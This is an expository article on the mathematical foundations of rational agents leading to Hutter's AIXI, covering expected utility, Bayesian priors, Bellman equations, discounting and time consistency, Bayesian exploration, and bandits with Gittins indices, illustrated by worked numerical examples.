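# Bayesian and Algorithmic Probability as Foundations for Rational Agents in Known and Unknown Environments

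## Agents, environments and expected reward

The mathematical theory of rational agents concerns what an agent should do when it is unsure what its actions will bring about. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on its surroundings, such as a person, a chess program or a thermostat. If the agent knows the probabilities that govern its surroundings, it can in principle calculate the best course of action. Otherwise, it needs a way to hold and revise beliefs, which Bayesian probability provides. Algorithmic probability, which measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the computer program that expresses it, provides the beliefs to start from. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined these parts into an idealised agent called AIXI. No computer can run AIXI exactly. It is a definition of ideal behaviour, and most of the theory consists of working out how good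 that behaviour is.

### The interaction loop

The agent and environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent chooses an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The history after cycle k is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₖeₖ. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, after every history. An environment μ gives the probability μ(eₖ | a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁aₖ) of each possible percept eₖ, given the history before cycle k and the agent's latest action aₖ. Apart from notation, Hutter (2003) starts from the same model in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

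Without the reward, the agent and the environment would be interchangeable. Hutter justifies the asymmetry by noting that humans will eventually be on the environment's side, and that they want to tell the machine what is good and bad and do not want to be told. Putting the reward inside the percept is also technically useful, because the agent need not know in advance what earns reward. Hutter observes in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* that an unknown rule for assigning losses or rewards then becomes another unknown feature of the environment and needs no separate treatment.

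The value of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward. Give each cycle k a weight γₖ, with weights that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and compute

(γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

averaged over all the histories that the policy and the environment could produce together. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value. The 2003 model has no discount and simply adds up the rewards until a fixed last cycle m; some such device is necessary, because an endless sum of rewards may have no limit.

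The probabilities in μ can represent real randomness in the environment, as with a die, or the agent's uncertainty about which deterministic environment it faces. The mathematics is the same in both cases and also covers combinations of the two.

### Why the whole history matters

Consider a vending machine that sells a drink for two coins and has no display. In each cycle, the customer inserts a coin, presses the button or waits, and then observes either a drink or nothing. The reward is 1 when a drink arrives and 0 otherwise. Suppose one customer inserts one coin and another inserts two, and each then waits and presses the button. Both observed nothing just before pressing, but only the second gets a drink. Knowing the last three or ten cycles is not always enough to predict the result either, because a customer can wait longer than that before pressing.

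A Markov decision process is the special case in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and the latest action, μ(eₖ | eₖ₋₁aₖ). The latest percept is then called a state, because it contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The vending machine becomes a Markov decision process if it has a display that shows the current credit. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, assumes such states. They are useful because they can recur, which lets an agent learn from earlier visits to the same state, as when a customer sees the display show two coins for the tenth time and can use what happened the previous nine times.

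The general theory does not assume that the environment is Markov. Any environment can be made Markov by treating each complete history as a state, which requires no assumption of short memory or of rules that stay fixed over time. But Hutter calls this reduction artificial, because each such state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. The agent therefore cannot learn by averaging over repeated visits to a state, and anything it learns has to come from beliefs about the rule that generates the histories.

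### Maximising expected utility

On the standard account, acting rationally under uncertainty means choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone leaving for a long walk who puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave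 it. The choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order, and something has to determine those distances.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used lotteries to assign numerical utilities to outcomes. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this example to explain their theorem, which rests on four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A (transitivity). If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good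 as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them (independence). An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and that function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts von Neumann and Morgenstern, who assume objective probability and derive subjective utility, with Leonard Savage (1954), who derives both probability and utility from preferences. In Savage's framework, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the agent ranks acts. Savage defined an agent as thinking rain more likely than snow if it would rather stake a prize on rain. From six axioms, he derived a utility function and a single probability function over states such that the agent ranks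 acts by expected utility. The best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent to ignore any states in which the acts being compared have the same outcome.

Savage's probability function is unique only for a given agent's preferences. A second agent may satisfy all six axioms with entirely different probabilities, and the theorem does not determine which of them is better informed. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which is compatible with treating everyone badly. They write that such principles by themselves "do not put any constraints on one's beliefs".

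The interaction loop has the same form as Savage's scheme, with policies as the acts and deterministic environments as the states. A deterministic policy and a deterministic environment together fix one history, which is the outcome. Hutter computes the value of a policy by multiplying its total reward in each deterministic environment by that environment's probability and summing the results, which matches Savage's formula term for term. Savage's theorem motivates this formula but doesn't quite prove it, because the proof needs a ranking of every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that no policy could bring about. The formula also assumes that the utility of a history is a sum of rewards collected step by step, which neither theorem implies.

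The axioms themselves have critics. The economist Maurice Allais (1953) devised a pair of choices that people regularly make in a way inconsistent with maximising expected utility. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the gamble. Only the part common to both options has changed, so the switch violates both independence and the sure-thing principle. It is still disputed whether the people or the axioms are at fault. The same encyclopedia's survey of rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility, though it still calls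 expected utility the prevailing theory. The theory of AIXI adopts expected utility unchanged.

### Bayes' rule and the missing prior

Savage's agent has probabilities; Bayes' rule says how they change with evidence. Let H₁, H₂, … be competing hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and D the data. Then

P(Hᵢ | D) = P(D | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / [P(D | H₁) P(H₁) + P(D | H₂) P(H₂) + …].

P(Hᵢ) is the prior, the probability of Hᵢ before seeing the data D, and P(Hᵢ | D) is the posterior, its probability afterward. An exercise in Hutter's lecture course *Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a disease that affects 1% of the population and a test that is correct for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Of 10,000 people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, while 9,900 are healthy and 99 of them also test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 1% to only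 50%, even though the test is 99% accurate. If the disease affected 10% of the population, the same result would raise the probability to about 92%.

The answer therefore depends on the prior. In the medical case statistics supply one, but often nothing does. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain of being among the best economists in the world. The student fails an examination, applies Bayes' rule correctly and concludes that the professors are not clever enough to recognise this talent. A hypothesis with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the evidence, so failing cannot change the student's mind. The student may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout.

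Gilboa and colleagues go further and argue that, where information is lacking, it can be more rational to admit having no prior than to invent one. For example, someone who knows neither word has no good reason to assign any particular probability to the claim that all "cydophines" are "abordites". Their objection has force, but an agent without a prior still has to act. They discuss falling back on a default choice, which gives up completeness, and planning for the worst case, which gives up the sure-thing principle. They concede that neither is perfectly rational. The theory of AIXI keeps the Bayesian framework and aims to remove the arbitrariness from the prior by including every computable hypothesis and giving more weight to those with shorter programs.

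### Computable hypotheses and universal machines

A function is computable if some fixed, finite list of mechanical instructions produces its output from its input. Alan Turing formalised this with an idealised machine that has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for the current symbol and internal state, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing's thesis is that some such machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. It is not a theorem, since "whatever a person could work out" has no formal definition, but every serious proposal for defining computation has yielded the same functions. Probabilities are real numbers with endless decimals, so an environment meets a weaker requirement and is computable if a program can approximate each of its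 probabilities to any desired accuracy.

A universal machine can imitate every other machine. Given a description of another machine and that machine's input, it does what the other machine would do. Hutter's course gives the example of a personal computer running an interpreter for the programming language Lisp. The computer is the universal machine, the interpreter describes a "Lisp machine", and the user's program is the input. One universal machine is therefore enough to express every computable hypothesis as a string of bits with a definite length.

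Because of this generality, no machine can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, as Turing proved in 1936. If one could, it could be used to build a machine R that takes the number of any machine, halts if that machine would run forever on its own number, and runs forever if it would halt. Given its own number, R would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction. A list of all programs therefore includes some that eventually stop producing output, and no general procedure can remove them. Much of the uncomputability in the theory of AIXI stems from this result.

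### Known or unknown, prediction or action

Richard Bellman's dynamic programming (1957) gave a step-by-step method for finding the best actions when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction (1964) gave a way to predict sequences when the probabilities are unknown. Hutter first presented a combination of the two in 2000 and developed it in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) starts from more elementary material and adds the progress of the following twenty years.

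Two distinctions organise the subject: whether the agent knows the environment, and whether its choices affect what happens next.

| | Environment known | Environment unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction only** | Minimise expected loss at each step | Solomonoff's induction |
| **Action** | Planning, by Bellman's method | AIXI |

Weather is the standard example of pure prediction. In Hutter's course, an agent chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while sunglasses give a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/8. Since neither choice affects tomorrow's weather, choosing the option with the lowest expected loss each day also minimizes expected loss over a lifetime. In chess, however, a move that wins a pawn now may lose the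 game, so the player has to weigh whole sequences of moves.

Acting differs even more from forecasting when the environment is unknown. A forecaster sees the day's weather whatever the forecast was, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took. A customer who always buys from the same vending machine never finds out what the one beside it sells, and trying it may waste two coins. Hutter proposes that the agent keep the calculation that would be correct in a known environment, but replace the true probabilities, which it doesn't know, with a weighted average over all the environments it considers possible.

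## Planning when the environment is known

An agent that knows its environment μ may still be unable to predict the next percept, as with the roll of a fair die, but it can plan by calculating the value of each policy and choosing the best. Hutter calls an agent that knows μ and plans perfectly AIμ.

### Discounted value

The usual choice for the weights γₖ in a policy's value is geometric discounting, which sets γₖ = γᵏ for a fixed number γ between 0 and 1, the discount factor. Each cycle of delay then multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The weights from cycle t onwards add up to γᵗ/(1 − γ). Dividing by this sum gives the value of a policy after a history h that ends just before cycle t:

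V(h) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ is the normalisation. It makes a reward of 1 in every cycle worth exactly 1, whatever the discount factor.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that, without discounting, an agent that maximises its average reward over a fixed lifetime does not care whether high rewards come early or late. If the lifetime is endless, such an agent can put off earning anything. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give one reason to use geometric discounting, which is that it suits an agent that survives each cycle with probability γ and does not care what happens after its death. But rationality does not require geometric discounting. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), economists use it because it is tractable, and Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in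 1937, himself stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

The discount factor can determine which action is best. Suppose action A pays 0.6 now and 0.2 at every later step, while action B pays nothing now and 1 at every later step. The current reward has weight 1 − γ and all later rewards together have weight γ, so

value of A = 0.6(1 − γ) + 0.2γ = 0.6 − 0.4γ, and value of B = γ.

B is better exactly when 1.4γ > 0.6, or γ > 3/7 (about 0.43). With γ = 0.3, A is worth 0.48 and B is worth 0.3. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 0.24 and B is worth 0.9.

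### The Bellman equations

The same split between the current reward and everything later works after any history. Write ha for the history h followed by action a, and hae for the same history followed by percept e, which contains the reward r. The value of a policy π then satisfies two equations:

V(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) V(ha),

V(ha) = Σₑ μ(e | ha) [(1 − γ)r + γV(hae)].

The first equation averages over the actions the policy might choose, and the second averages over the percepts the environment might return. These are the Bellman equations for histories. For other kinds of discounting, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) replaces 1 − γ with the current cycle's share of the remaining weight and γ with the combined share of all later cycles.

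The optimal value V* is the highest value that any policy can achieve. Its equation has a maximum where the first equation above has an average:

V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ μ(e | ha) [(1 − γ)r + γV*(hae)].

An optimal policy always picks an action that attains this maximum. If several actions tie, it can pick any of them.

### Expectimax

The equation defines V* in terms of V* one cycle later, so the calculation needs a starting point. A fixed last cycle m provides one, because the future value after it is zero. The agent calculates the value of each action in cycle m by averaging over the possible percepts, and keeps the best action for each history. It then uses these values to calculate those for cycle m − 1, and so on back to the present. This procedure is called expectimax because it alternates expectations with maxima.

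For example, an agent has two cycles left and does not discount future rewards. A prize is behind one of two doors, with probability 1/2 for each. In the first cycle, the agent can either look through a window, which gives no reward but shows where the prize is, or pick up a coin for a reward of 0.4. In the second cycle, it opens one door and receives a reward of 1 if the prize is there.

The calculation starts with the second cycle. If the agent looked in the first cycle, the right door is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the maximum is 1. If it took the coin instead, either door is worth 0.5. In the first cycle, looking is therefore worth 0 + 1 = 1 and taking the coin is worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent should look.

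The order of the operations matters here. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could not use what it saw through the window. It would expect only 0.5 from looking, and would take the coin. Hutter therefore nests the maxima and sums in chronological order. If h is the history before cycle k, the best action aₖ is the one that attains the first maximum in

max over aₖ, Σ over eₖ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) μ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ).

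With A actions and E percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of branches by A × E, so a tree that covers n cycles has (A × E)ⁿ leaves. Two actions and two percepts give about a million leaves after ten cycles. Searching this tree is still far less work than comparing complete policies one at a time. A deterministic policy for those ten cycles has to specify an action for each of 1,023 possible percept sequences, so there are 2¹⁰²³ such policies, or about 10³⁰⁸.

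Even the tree is impractical for realistic agents. Hutter considers something like an agent with a camera and a screen, a lifetime of around 2³² cycles, and around 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible action-percept pairs. Its tree would be impossibly large after one cycle, and the agent would never encounter most of the percepts in it.

A Markov decision process avoids this growth because all histories that end in the same state have the same future. The agent can calculate one value for each state in each cycle instead of one for each history. With two actions and two states, each step back from the horizon requires multiplying a probability by a value eight times, regardless of the number of histories.

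### How far ahead to look

Discounting lets an agent that lives forever plan over a finite number of cycles. Leike defines the effective horizon for a tolerance ε as the smallest number of cycles H such that the cycles after the next H carry at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting with discount factor γ, the fraction beyond H cycles is γᴴ, so the effective horizon is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the ratio is about 458.2, so the effective horizon is 459 cycles. Hutter's lecture course instead uses a tolerance of one half, which gives about 69 cycles for the same γ.

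Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, those beyond the effective horizon contribute at most ε to the value. A plan that is best for the next 459 steps therefore falls at most 0.01 short of the optimal value, whatever the agent does afterwards. But searching that far ahead is still difficult, because with two actions and two percepts the tree has about 10²⁷⁶ leaves.

Under geometric discounting, the effective horizon stays the same throughout the agent's life, but it grows if the weights fall more slowly. For example, if the weight of cycle k is 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights from cycle k onwards add up to 1/k, and the effective horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 is 99k. The agent looks 99 cycles ahead at the start and 99,000 ahead in cycle 1,000. Hutter considers a horizon proportional to the agent's age natural because nobody has to pick a timescale in advance.

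An agent with a short horizon can miss large rewards even when it knows its environment completely. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, tested an approximate version of AIμ in a small, fully known environment. In every cycle, the agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a route that took six cycles to reach a reward of 1,000 and gave nothing before then. With discount factors of 0.4 or less, the agent kept taking the small reward and collected 792 in 200 cycles. With factors of 0.6 or more, it collected 33,000. At 0.5 its choices were inconsistent, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to inaccuracy in the approximate search.

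### Abandoning the plan

An agent with geometric discounting will act the same way, apart from ties, whether it chooses a complete policy at the start or recalculates the best action in every cycle. This may not hold if the agent's weights on rewards change as time passes. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent in cycle k gives to a reward in cycle t. Discounting is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that was best in an earlier cycle is still best later.

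Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose the $100 once it is available immediately. Hyperbolic discounting, with d(k, t) = 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), can produce this reversal. If κ = 1 and each cycle is a day, the $110 is initially worth 110/32, or about 3.44, and the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100. An agent with geometric discounting compares 110γ with 100 on both occasions, so it does not switch.

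Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent gets no reward because it keeps changing its plan. In each cycle the agent can wait or cash in, and it can cash in only once. Cashing in gives a reward of 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2, 3/4 in cycle 3 and so on. Suppose the agent counts only the rewards in the current cycle and the next one, and weights them equally. In cycle 1 it waits, intending to collect 2/3 in cycle 2. In cycle 2 it waits again, intending to collect 3/4 in cycle 3. It does the same in every later cycle, so it never cashes in. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 cashes in during cycle 3, because the increase from 3/4 to 4/5 is too small to make up for another cycle's delay.

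Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which discount functions are consistent. For each cycle k there must be a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, the relative weights of any two future cycles must stay the same as those cycles approach. This condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. To see why it is necessary, suppose the relative weights of cycles 50 and 51 change between cycle 1 and cycle 20. Then there is some pair of rewards, one received in cycle 50 and the other in cycle 51, for which the agent's preference in cycle 20 is the reverse of its preference in cycle 1.

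Suppose an agent's discounting restarts at each step, so that a weight depends only on the delay t − k. By the theorem, the agent keeps to its plans only if the ratio between the weights for delays of n and n + 1 cycles is the same for every n. Its discounting must therefore be geometric, as Robert Strotz had already shown in 1955. An agent that restarts geometric discounting with a different factor each time, as in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, may not keep to its plans. For example, an agent with a factor of 0.5 today and 0.4 tomorrow will plan today to choose B over A tomorrow, since 0.5 is more than 3/7, but tomorrow it will choose A, since 0.4 is less than 3/7.

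Other discount functions are consistent if the weight they give each cycle does not depend on when the agent is planning. Weighting cycle t by 1/t² is consistent, but weighting it by 1/(t − k + 1)², where k is the current cycle, is not. Similarly, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts a fixed lifetime, which is consistent, with a horizon that always extends the same number of steps ahead, which is not. An agent with such a moving horizon plans badly because it wrongly predicts its own later actions.

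Small departures from consistency cause limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound this loss, measured by the agent's original weights, by summing the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors are therefore mostly harmless, and so is ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant horizon. But the differences can accumulate, and in some environments the loss comes close to the bound.

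An agent that knows how its weights will change can take its future choices into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent in each cycle as a separate player in a game. In one of their examples, the agent can stop for a reward that it values at 8 or continue towards rewards that it values at 9. But it knows that if it continues, its weights will change and it will instead choose rewards that it now values at only 5, so it should stop and take the 8. When the weights have a finite sum, such a game always has an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own action, but it may have several. The example of the agent that never collected its reward has one equilibrium in which the agent collects 1/2 in cycle 1 and another in which it collects 2/3 in cycle 2. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent discounting.

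### When an optimal policy exists

Some decision problems have no best option. For example, if the agent can name any positive whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n, choosing n + 1 would always give a larger reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the sets of actions and observations are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Leike adds that the policy can be deterministic, so the agent never needs to randomise.

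Two policies that agree for a long time have nearly the same value, because the remaining cycles carry little weight. Since the sets of actions and percepts are finite, there are also only finitely many deterministic ways to behave over any given number of cycles. The proof combines these facts to show that some policy attains the highest value instead of only coming arbitrarily close to it.

Lattimore and Hutter extend the theorem to weights with an infinite sum, provided that the expected remaining value shrinks to zero under every policy. As stated, this condition is too weak. It holds in the environment where the agent can wait or cash in, even without discounting, because under any single policy the remaining value eventually falls to zero, either because the agent has cashed in or because it never will. But cashing in one cycle later always gives a larger reward, so no policy is best.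 The proof works if the remaining value shrinks to zero at a common rate for all policies, which a finite sum of weights guarantees.

### Computing the plan and choosing the reward

Even when an optimal policy exists and the agent knows μ, finding it may take far more computation than is available. Methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which Hutter and colleagues cover in their textbook, approximate an optimal policy by sampling parts of the search tree.

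More computing power would not help anyone decide which rewards to give the agent. Hutter remarks that unlimited computation would make it trivial to play chess optimally, but not to drive a car. The rules of chess define winning, but it is hard even to state precisely what a good driver should achieve.

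## Acting on a prior when the environment is unknown

In an unknown environment, Hutter's agent plans using a weighted average of the environments it considers possible. The weights start as the agent's prior and change with what it observes.

### The mixture environment

Let M be a finite or countable class of environments. Give each environment ν in M a weight w(ν) > 0, so that the weights add up to 1. The mixture environment ξ assigns the percepts e₁…eₙ, given the actions a₁…aₙ, the probability

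ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ), summed over all ν in M.

The weight w(ν) is the agent's initial degree of belief that ν is the true environment. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight

w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h when the agent takes the actions in h. The agent can also update one cycle at a time. After action a and percept e, it multiplies each weight by ν(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha), so an environment gains weight if it gave the new percept a higher probability than the mixture did. Only percepts change the weights. The agent learns nothing from its own choice of action until it sees the result.

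The mixture's probability for the next percept is the posterior average of the candidates' probabilities:

ξ(e | ha) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | ha).

This formula gives a probability for each next percept after every history and action, which is all that an environment has to do. The agent also knows ξ completely, because it knows the candidates and the weights. It can therefore plan with the same Bellman equation as before, with ξ in place of μ:

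V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) [(1 − γ)r + γV*(hae)],

and a policy that always attains the maximum is Bayes-optimal. The agent that had to find a prize behind one of two doors was already solving a problem of this kind. Its environment was an equal mixture of one with the prize on the left and one with the prize on the right.

### The value of information

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, or arms, in each cycle. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain arm gives either 1 every time (prior weight 0.4) or 0 every time (prior weight 0.6), so the expected reward from its first pull is 0.4. An agent with only one cycle left should pull the safe arm, because the uncertain arm's expected reward is 0.1 lower.

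With ten cycles left and no discounting, the agent should try the uncertain arm. If it pays, the posterior weight of the paying environment rises from 0.4 to 1, and the agent keeps pulling the same arm for a total of 10. If it does not pay, the agent uses the safe arm for the remaining nine cycles and collects 4.5. Trying the arm is therefore worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7,

while always using the safe arm is worth 5. It is also better to try early. Waiting one cycle lowers the total to 6.5, because a paying arm then has one cycle fewer in which to pay.

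With endless cycles and geometric discounting by a factor γ, trying the arm is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5γ = 0.4 + 0.3γ. This exceeds 0.5 when γ is greater than 1/3.

Information has value in this calculation, even without an exploration bonus, because expectimax follows each possible percept to the action the agent would take after seeing it. If the agent instead treated the uncertain arm as a machine with a fixed 40% chance of paying on each pull, it would value ten pulls at 4 and never try the arm. In the mixture, the chance of payment is 0.4 on the first pull but either 0 or 1 on every later pull. The mixture's predictions therefore depend on past percepts, although neither candidate environment's do. More generally, a mixture of Markov decision processes is not itself a Markov decision process, as Hutter notes in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based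 on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002).

The same paper relates values in the mixture to values in the candidate environments. For any fixed policy π, the value in the mixture is the weighted average

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

For optimal values, the relation is only an inequality:

V*(ξ) ≤ Σ w(ν) V*(ν).

The right-hand side is the reward an agent could expect if it were told the true environment before it started. In the ten-cycle example, this is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The agent should therefore give up at most 7 − 6.7 = 0.3 in reward to learn in advance whether the uncertain arm gives reward.

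A Bayes-optimal agent does not give up reward for information it cannot use. If the uncertain arm also had a lamp of unknown colour unrelated to reward, the agent would not sacrifice any reward to see the lamp. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns. By contrast, *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025) studies an agent that aims to learn as much as possible about its environment in a limited number of steps. In one example, the agent stays in one state for six steps to gather information, then moves to a state it can never leave. A reward-maximising agent would do this only if the information or the second state led to more reward.

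Adding a bonus for information can give different results from planning in the mixture. In 1999, Richard Dearden and colleagues proposed a bonus that estimates how much the agent would gain by learning an action's exact value. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that this bonus is an upper bound on the benefit of exploring for one step. With one cycle left in the two-arm example, the uncertain arm gets a bonus of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which raises its total score to 0.6, so it beats the safe arm. Expectimax gives the information no value in this case because the agent has no later cycle in which to use it.

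### Bandits and the Gittins index

The two-arm example is a small bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the usual version, each arm's rewards come from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the agent learns only about the arm it pulls. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an online shop shows each customer one advertisement and sees only whether that customer buys.

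In 1933, William Thompson suggested choosing each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. In the two-arm example, Thompson's rule tries the uncertain arm with probability 0.4, whether one cycle remains or a million. Richard Bellman applied dynamic programming to bandits in 1956, including the case of one known and one unknown arm. Bellman's method accounts for the remaining time, but it requires a lot of computation when there are many arms. If the agent's belief about each of ten arms can take 100 forms, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations to plan for.

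John Gittins proved in 1979 that the agent can avoid these combinations. It calculates a number for each arm separately, the Gittins index, and always pulls the arm with the highest index. The index is the highest discounted average reward obtainable from that arm alone, if the agent can stop pulling it at any time:

index = maximum over stopping rules of E[r₁ + γr₂ + …] / E[1 + γ + …],

where both sums run until the agent stops and E denotes the expected value. Another way to define the index is by comparison with a safe arm. In *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019), it is the fixed reward from a safe arm that would make the agent indifferent between the two. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes this fixed amount as a charge for each further pull, and gives the discounted average as an equivalent definition.

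For the uncertain arm in the example, the best stopping rule is to stop after the first pull if it pays nothing and otherwise to continue forever. The expected discounted reward is 0.4/(1 − γ), and the expected discounted number of pulls is 0.4/(1 − γ) + 0.6. Dividing gives

index = 0.4 / (1 − 0.6γ).

The index equals 0.5 at γ = 1/3, which agrees with the earlier calculation. At γ = 0.9 it is about 0.87, so the agent should try this arm even if a safe arm pays 0.86 every time. An arm that always paid 0.4 would have the same expected reward on the first pull, but its index would be 0.4, because the agent would have nothing to learn from it.

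Gittins's theorem requires geometric discounting and an endless sequence of pulls. The arms must also be independent, and an arm must not change while the agent is pulling another. Independence matters because the index ignores what one action reveals about others. In the two-door example, looking through the window gave no reward, so its index would be zero, but it was the best first action. According to *The Gittins Index* (2025), the index has promising uses where independence holds, such as scheduling computer jobs to avoid very long delays.

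### Adding the belief to the state

In most environments, an action affects the agent's later situation as well as its immediate reward. Duff and Barto describe optimal learning in general Markov decision processes as intractable and use bandits as local approximations (*Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*). *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002) studied ways to compute policies for the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, now the standard formulation of the problem. A state in this process consists of the state s of the original process and the agent's current belief φ about the transition probabilities.

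For example, suppose an action can either move the agent forward or send it back to the start, with unknown probabilities. A convenient prior is one imaginary observation of each outcome. After three forward moves and one return, the counts are 4 and 2, so the agent gives another forward move a probability of 4/6. If it moves forward again, the counts become 5 and 2. The belief changes in a predictable way once the agent sees where it has landed, so the pair (s, φ) contains everything the agent needs for planning. If the rewards R(s, a) are known, the Bellman equation is

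V*(s, φ) = maxₐ [(1 − γ)R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, φ) V*(s′, φ′)], summed over the next states s′,

where P comes from the counts and φ′ includes the new observation.

This is the earlier Bellman equation for ξ with the history compressed into a state and a set of counts. The optimal policy of the enlarged process is therefore the Bayes-optimal policy for the unknown one, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. Even with this compression, the enlarged process can still be very large. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that if every state can follow every other, a process with S states has Sᵗ reachable combinations of state and belief after t steps. With five states, that is nearly ten million after ten steps.

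A Bayes-optimal agent usually gets less reward at first than an agent that already knows its environment. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The best policy is to begin by driving and braking a few times to test the surface, even though this slows the first race.

### How good the predictions become

So far, the agent's plan is optimal only by its own prior. Whether it does well in the true environment μ depends partly on how closely ξ matches μ. Assume that the class M contains μ, which is the grain of truth condition. The sum that defines ξ then includes the term w(μ)μ and no negative terms, so

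ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) ≥ w(μ) μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ).

This inequality, called dominance, means that the mixture can underestimate the probability of any percept sequence by a factor of at most 1/w(μ), however long the sequence is.

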